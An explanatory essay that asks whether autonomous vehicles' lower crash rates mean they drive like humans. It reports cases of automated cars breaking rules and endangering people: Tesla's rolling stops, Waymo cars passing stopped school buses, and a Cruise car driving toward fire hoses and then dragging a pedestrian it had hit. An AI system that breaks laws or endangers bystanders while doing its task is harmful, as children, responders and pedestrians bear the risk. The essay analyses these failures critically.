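In early 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars running a test version of Full Self-Driving. The software could take a car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same at an empty junction, but the law requires a complete stop. Tesla removed the function with a software update.

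The recall made the cars follow traffic law more closely but drive less like people. A policy trained on recordings of ordinary driving would probably learn to roll through stop signs, and a passenger asked whether the driver seemed human might well count a full stop at an empty junction as evidence that it wasn't. Tesla said at the time that it knew of no crashes caused by the rolling-stop function, so the case for removing it rested on a written rule rather than on crash data or likeness to human driving.

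### More assertive Waymo cars

Press reports in 2025 described Waymo's cars as more assertive than before, changing lanes more readily and waiting less for others to go first. The company said it had made the change because a car that hesitates too much disrupts the traffic around it.

At a busy four-way stop, human drivers often edge forward to claim a turn, and one who never does may wait a long time. The law sets who has priority but not how long others must wait if that driver doesn't go, so a car can become more assertive without breaking any rule. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn, though nothing links the U-turn to the more assertive style. They found no driver to ticket. From July 2026, a state law allows police to send the company a notice instead.

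The crash figures show no sign that the change did much harm. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent in both September 2025 and June 2026, and more than half of its driverless miles were driven after September 2025. The two calculations use somewhat different benchmarks, though, so comparing them might not reveal a modest increase in crashes.

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing, with exceptions for some divided roads. Most people stop, but bus drivers report many who do not. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars in December, but the district reported more violations after the update.

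Human drivers usually do the correct thing in this situation, but the car did not. None of the reported violations had injured a child by the time of the recall, so none appears in Waymo's injury rate. They would also be hard to find by looking at crashes, because if a child were hit in one of every 10,000 illegal passes, a fleet could make hundreds of them before anybody was hurt.

### Emergency scenes

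In July 2026 the US government warned about automated vehicles that interfere with emergency responders. As early as January 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, approached hoses at a fire in San Francisco, and firefighters broke one of its windows to stop it. California law forbids driving over a fire hose without permission or protection for the hose, but most people would stay away from one without knowing the law. A person can also respond when a firefighter shouts and waves. California now requires companies to let responders speak to someone responsible for the car, and to direct their cars away from an emergency area when responders ask.

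A worse failure followed in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocking her in front of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the car then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with her pinned underneath, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions but was a terrible response to this one, and the car did it because it did not recognise that somebody was beneath it. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

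### How a safer fleet can fail strangely

A crash rate combines different kinds of failure. Suppose people have 100 crashes over a certain distance, and an automated fleet has 15 of the same kinds plus five that no attentive human would have. The fleet's rate is 80 percent lower, but a quarter of its crashes would baffle a human driver. This can happen because the policy and the person have different strengths. The policy never drinks or looks at a phone, and its sensors cover every direction at once, but a person seeing a fire hose in the road for the first time knows what it is for and can work out what to do.

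Crash rates also leave out many failures. A car that blocks a fire engine for three minutes may contribute to a death in a burning building without hitting anything.

Mistakes are also more correlated across a fleet than among human drivers. If one person misunderstands a school bus's stop sign, the drivers behind will probably understand it, but every car running the same faulty software may make the same mistake on the same morning. One good update can correct all the cars at once, which is impossible with a city's human drivers, though Austin's experience suggests that the first update may not be enough.

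Better outcomes therefore don't show equivalent behaviour, and they give limited assurance about situations the fleet has rarely encountered. A low crash rate does show that the policy handles common dangers well. Waymo argues that at its scale even unusual events, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked car, happen regularly. This argument is strong for events that come up every week and lead to reportable injuries when they go wrong, but weaker for rarer events such as a pedestrian being trapped under the car.

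### The case for judging by results

One could reply that none of this matters much if fewer people get hurt. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the distance in which its cars had 183. A regulator who kept the fleet off the road until its failures resembled those of human drivers would have accepted about 841 more injury crashes. Even if the true benchmark were half as high, the difference would be more than 300.

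The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, takes this side. In the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, chief executive Jonathan Adkins objects that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as wanting data from millions of miles to count for more than "a single viral video". Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

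Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The IIHS study, published later, weakens that claim for Waymo's reportable crashes. The claim remains reasonable for deaths and for companies that do not publish their mileage.

Few critics want the car to copy human failures, and the argument from results is strong against those who do. Austin's school district, for example, wanted the cars to stop for buses, which would add a few seconds per stop and would not require them to drive worse anywhere else. Cases are harder when one change makes some crashes rarer and others more common. Stopping at once after every collision would have prevented the pedestrian in San Francisco from being dragged, but it would leave more damaged cars in live traffic,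 where somebody else might run into them.
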